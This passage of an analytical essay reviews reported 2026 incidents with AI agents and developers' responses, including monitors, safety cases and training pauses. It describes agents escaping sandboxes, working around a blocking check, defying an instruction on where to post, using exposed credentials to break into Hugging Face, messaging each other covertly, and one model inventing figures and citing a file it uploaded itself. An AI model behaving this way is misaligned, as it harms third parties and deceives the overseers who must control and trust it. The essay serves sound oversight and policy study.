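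Claude also writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure measures how much work Claude does more than how much authority it has, because people still review the code. Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, much like at the software firm that doubled its output and ended up with fewer human reviews per change.

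OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By OpenAI's figures, though, agents still can't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

None of these figures covers what the agents may do without asking. We can learn more about that from the incidents of 2026, because investigators had to work out what each agent was allowed to do and where it exceeded those permissions.

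### A model that lost its access and got it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the most complete published case of an agent's autonomy being reduced and then restored. The agent ran on a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored what it did.

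In one test, the agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the agent instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, stood in the way. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this agent spent an hour finding a way out and then submitted its work.

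OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The publication could not be undone, but it did little harm because the secret was only a training trick. Publishing a customer list the same way would have been a serious leak.

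In another case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When an automated check blocked it, the agent worked around the check and said so in its comments. OpenAI concluded that reviewing single actions was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then withdrew staff access to the model and made four changes:

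- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

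As in the rule for the shop's agent, OpenAI withdrew authority quickly, used saved cases to test the fix, and restored only limited access. But it didn't publish a detection rate or the number of cases it replayed, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. The "low-severity" rating is also debatable for some of the misses. In one, the agent tried without a good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI would learn more from these near misses by asking what would have happened if the agent had succeeded.

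The user also makes the final decision when the monitor pauses a session, and can review what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. Reducing them is sensible because users who see many false alarms may start dismissing them, as they do approval prompts.

### The Hugging Face incident

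OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it concluded that other work by its agents had probably led to a break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents were doing a cybersecurity evaluation, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

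The agents had permission to run code inside sandboxes and fetch software packages from an internal server, but not to use the internet directly. They reached the internet anyway, used other people's login credentials that they found exposed there, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

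Some of the trouble began with permissions that OpenAI had granted. It gave the agents a shared login to the internal server so they could fetch packages. From May, agents also used this login to leave messages for one another. Nobody had intended this, but the login allowed it without the agents exploiting any vulnerability. A login that let each agent only download packages would have fitted the task better.

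The technical report also shows that OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Caused the package server to fail after taking administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, removed the shared login from new work and fixed known weaknesses |
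| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, traced it and began containment |

About 54 days passed between the first observations in May and the detection in July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

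The restart on 7 July is the clearest error under the rules for restoring authority. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and let the evaluations continue, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Repairing known weaknesses was reasonable, but it did not address the agents' persistence, which was the larger problem. OpenAI had also trained the experimental model while the message board and the internet route were available, so the model may have learned to look for them.

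METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the attacking agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored answers, rather than to steal the answers. Limits on individual agents offer little protection in such a case, because once one agent had found and shared working credentials, stopping it would not have stopped the others.

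Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the experimental model and restricted researchers' access to it, according to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026). It also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for certain work involving code or tools. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored attempts) for models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

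Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, which left some work involving tools unmonitored. The company has since extended monitoring to all evaluations and to all frontier training runs that involve tools. When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, it found that the system would have sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

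That replay is encouraging, but its designers already knew what they were looking for. It also addresses only part of the problem, because alerts did reach people on 27 June and 5 July, and an earlier alert prevents harm only if the person who receives it stops the agent.

The incident is weak evidence about the agents that customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and the July agents ran without the review systems used in products. The incident is stronger evidence about early-stage agents at any organization, because an adopter testing a new agent often has loose permissions, incomplete monitoring and staff who treat the work as only a test.

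### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic had misconfigured these evaluations. The models were allowed to attack as part of a test, but the settings did not confine them to it. Unlike the agent that ignored an instruction to post only to Slack, these models were doing roughly what they had been asked to do, which can still cause serious harm. The shop would make a similar mistake if it tested its agent on fake refunds and forgot to disconnect the payment account. A better-behaved agent might help, but the shop should check the connection before the test begins.

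On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This response was similar to OpenAI's. Twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had described the two companies as taking different positions, with Anthropic arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

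### A cancelled release and an eleven-day pause

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two areas (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it was worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has permitted. The model would proceed without asking and sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

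OpenAI decided not to release the model after a comparison with the previous version showed a regression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the work behind this version may still be used. It has not published how large the regression was or what result would have been good enough for release.

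Exceeding authority and leaving that out of the report are worse together than either is alone. If an agent honestly reports that it exceeded its authority, the user can reverse some of the damage and tighten the permission, but if the report omits the action, the user has no reason to look for a problem.

A separate incident led OpenAI to pause much more of its work. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error during training to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. In July, detection had come about eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. The September incident is better evidence than the replay that the monitoring works, because nobody had planned it, but it is only one case.

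OpenAI contained the incident and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, which together allowed agents to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

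OpenAI says the exercise found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two findings may be compatible, since the review came earlier in the year. Still, OpenAI itself decided when the environment was safe enough to resume.

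### Did developers set the stages in advance?

Before the incidents, OpenAI already had some rules in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts models by dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so the requirement for safeguards during development was relevant before customers received the model.

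But a capability rating is of limited use to on-call staff deciding whether an agent probing the internal network may keep running, because they need to know which behaviour ends a test and who can restart it. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's reasons for holding back its largest run. OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended, but it gave no figure for how much would be enough.

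By November, OpenAI had a scheme that looks much more like staged delegation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes | Containment and monitoring, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Monitoring of all use involving tools, with more reliance on the model's own behaviour |
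| External deployment | Customers and the wider public | The model's behaviour and the safeguards built into the product |

A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The protections change with the stage because OpenAI has less reason to trust a model early in training, and a model in wider use needs more access to be useful. This sensible design corrects the natural mistake of watching an agent least while it is only being tested. But OpenAI does not say what evidence each review requires, and it says only that its internal safety group "may" review the decisions.

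OpenAI therefore set capability thresholds in advance but worked out many of its operating rules after agents had broken the old ones. With the long-running model, OpenAI had already limited its use and was watching for trouble, but it designed the monitor and the conditions for restoring access only after trouble occurred. Learning this way is normal with new technology, but it is uncomfortable here because some of the harm fell on other people. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

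OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Reuters reported that the company also chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI replied that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

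On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for regularly disclosing rogue AI incidents, along with six new cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". Any employee can now flag an incident for investigation, but technical staff still decide which ones to publish.

Two of the cases are closer to ordinary delegation than the attack on Hugging Face was. In one, a model answering a routine question about a California county's earnings used an exposed access key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. In the other, a model correctly worked out a list of large lakes. When asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts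 & deception* dates the discovery of both to 25 May. OpenAI cautions that individual reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### What would safety cases change?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

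On 27 June, OpenAI's evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The main change under a safety case is that the evaluation would continue only if someone had shown beforehand why it was safe. Evidence against any of the reasons given would put permission to continue in doubt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines would work roughly as follows:

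1. The team responsible for a training run sets out why its training methods, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough.
2. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
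4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem may invalidate the case, such as a newly found security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the runs affected.
6. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

The fourth rule would probably not have stopped the agents in June, because staff answered the alert and decided to let the evaluation run. The fifth might have stopped them on 5 July, when responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed two days later. Under the fifth rule, it would instead have had to ask whether its argument for containment still held.

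This would have required rules that covered evaluations, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's November scheme closes some of that gap by requiring safety reviews at all three stages.

A written dissent is useful because it makes arguing the other side part of someone's job. In the shop, the accountant could write a page on how a higher refund limit might go wrong, and the manager would have to answer it before signing. Individual vetoes also help, since one doubtful reviewer can't be outvoted. But every reviewer named in the guidelines is a senior employee of a company that benefits when training continues. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't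 all held at one level of management.

He also objects that the guidelines do not count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up. He is right that such attempts should count, for the same reason that the shop should count near misses as well as losses. Someone would have to separate real attempts from ordinary errors, such as a program trying to download a missing file.

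### Does competition prevent developers from pausing?

Before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change was in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

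The change is understandable, because if Anthropic stops alone and a less careful rival overtakes it, the world may be no safer. But the condition excuses a developer from pausing when the race is close, which is when the race model predicts the fewest precautions. If every leading developer adopted the same condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause. The condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because each company judges its own lead.

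Competition did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from later pausing some of their work. OpenAI halted part of its training in August and much more in September. It also cancelled a release while Anthropic had, in thezvi's view, a clear edge with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI said in August that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also halted some work, even though its pledge was weaker.

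These pauses were short and partial, however. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in all, and both followed security failures. The company was also under public scrutiny, and by late September Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. The 2026 record is good evidence that developers under pressure will pause for 11 days to repair a sandbox. It is very little evidence that they would take the much harder step of pausing for a year if nobody could show that a more capable model would be safe.

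Several developers have since asked for ways to slow down together. In June Anthropic called for a verifiable mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development worldwide. In August Axios reported that the frontier companies had joined in signing a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but noted that none of the measures at OpenAI or Anthropic amounted to stopping. In September staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper that warned AI might soon automate AI research and urged governments to find out quickly what was happening.

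In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most specific proposal. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the proposal.

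Others rejected a slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development, and President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Trump, Huang and the investor David Sacks among those who think the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe. Their position has some merit where delay would keep useful products from people who need them. It is weaker for agents in a developer's own tests, because one such test involved Hugging Face without its agreement.

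Commercial interest doesn't show who is right. Huang sells the chips that developers use to train models, so a slowdown could reduce his sales. A leading developer might also welcome a slower race that protects its position. The most informative commitments are therefore those that require a company to give something up before its rivals act. In remarks reported by Financial Express, Altman similarly criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are.

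But OpenAI also wants rules that bind all developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A later proposal by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. It also notes that the proposal does not settle what the first threshold is or how to pass it.

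Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could fill some of those gaps. It would be most useful if, before the next incident, it specified which behaviour must stop a run and what evidence a developer needs to restart it. A rival's progress would then be no reason to restart early, since the rival would have to meet the same conditions.
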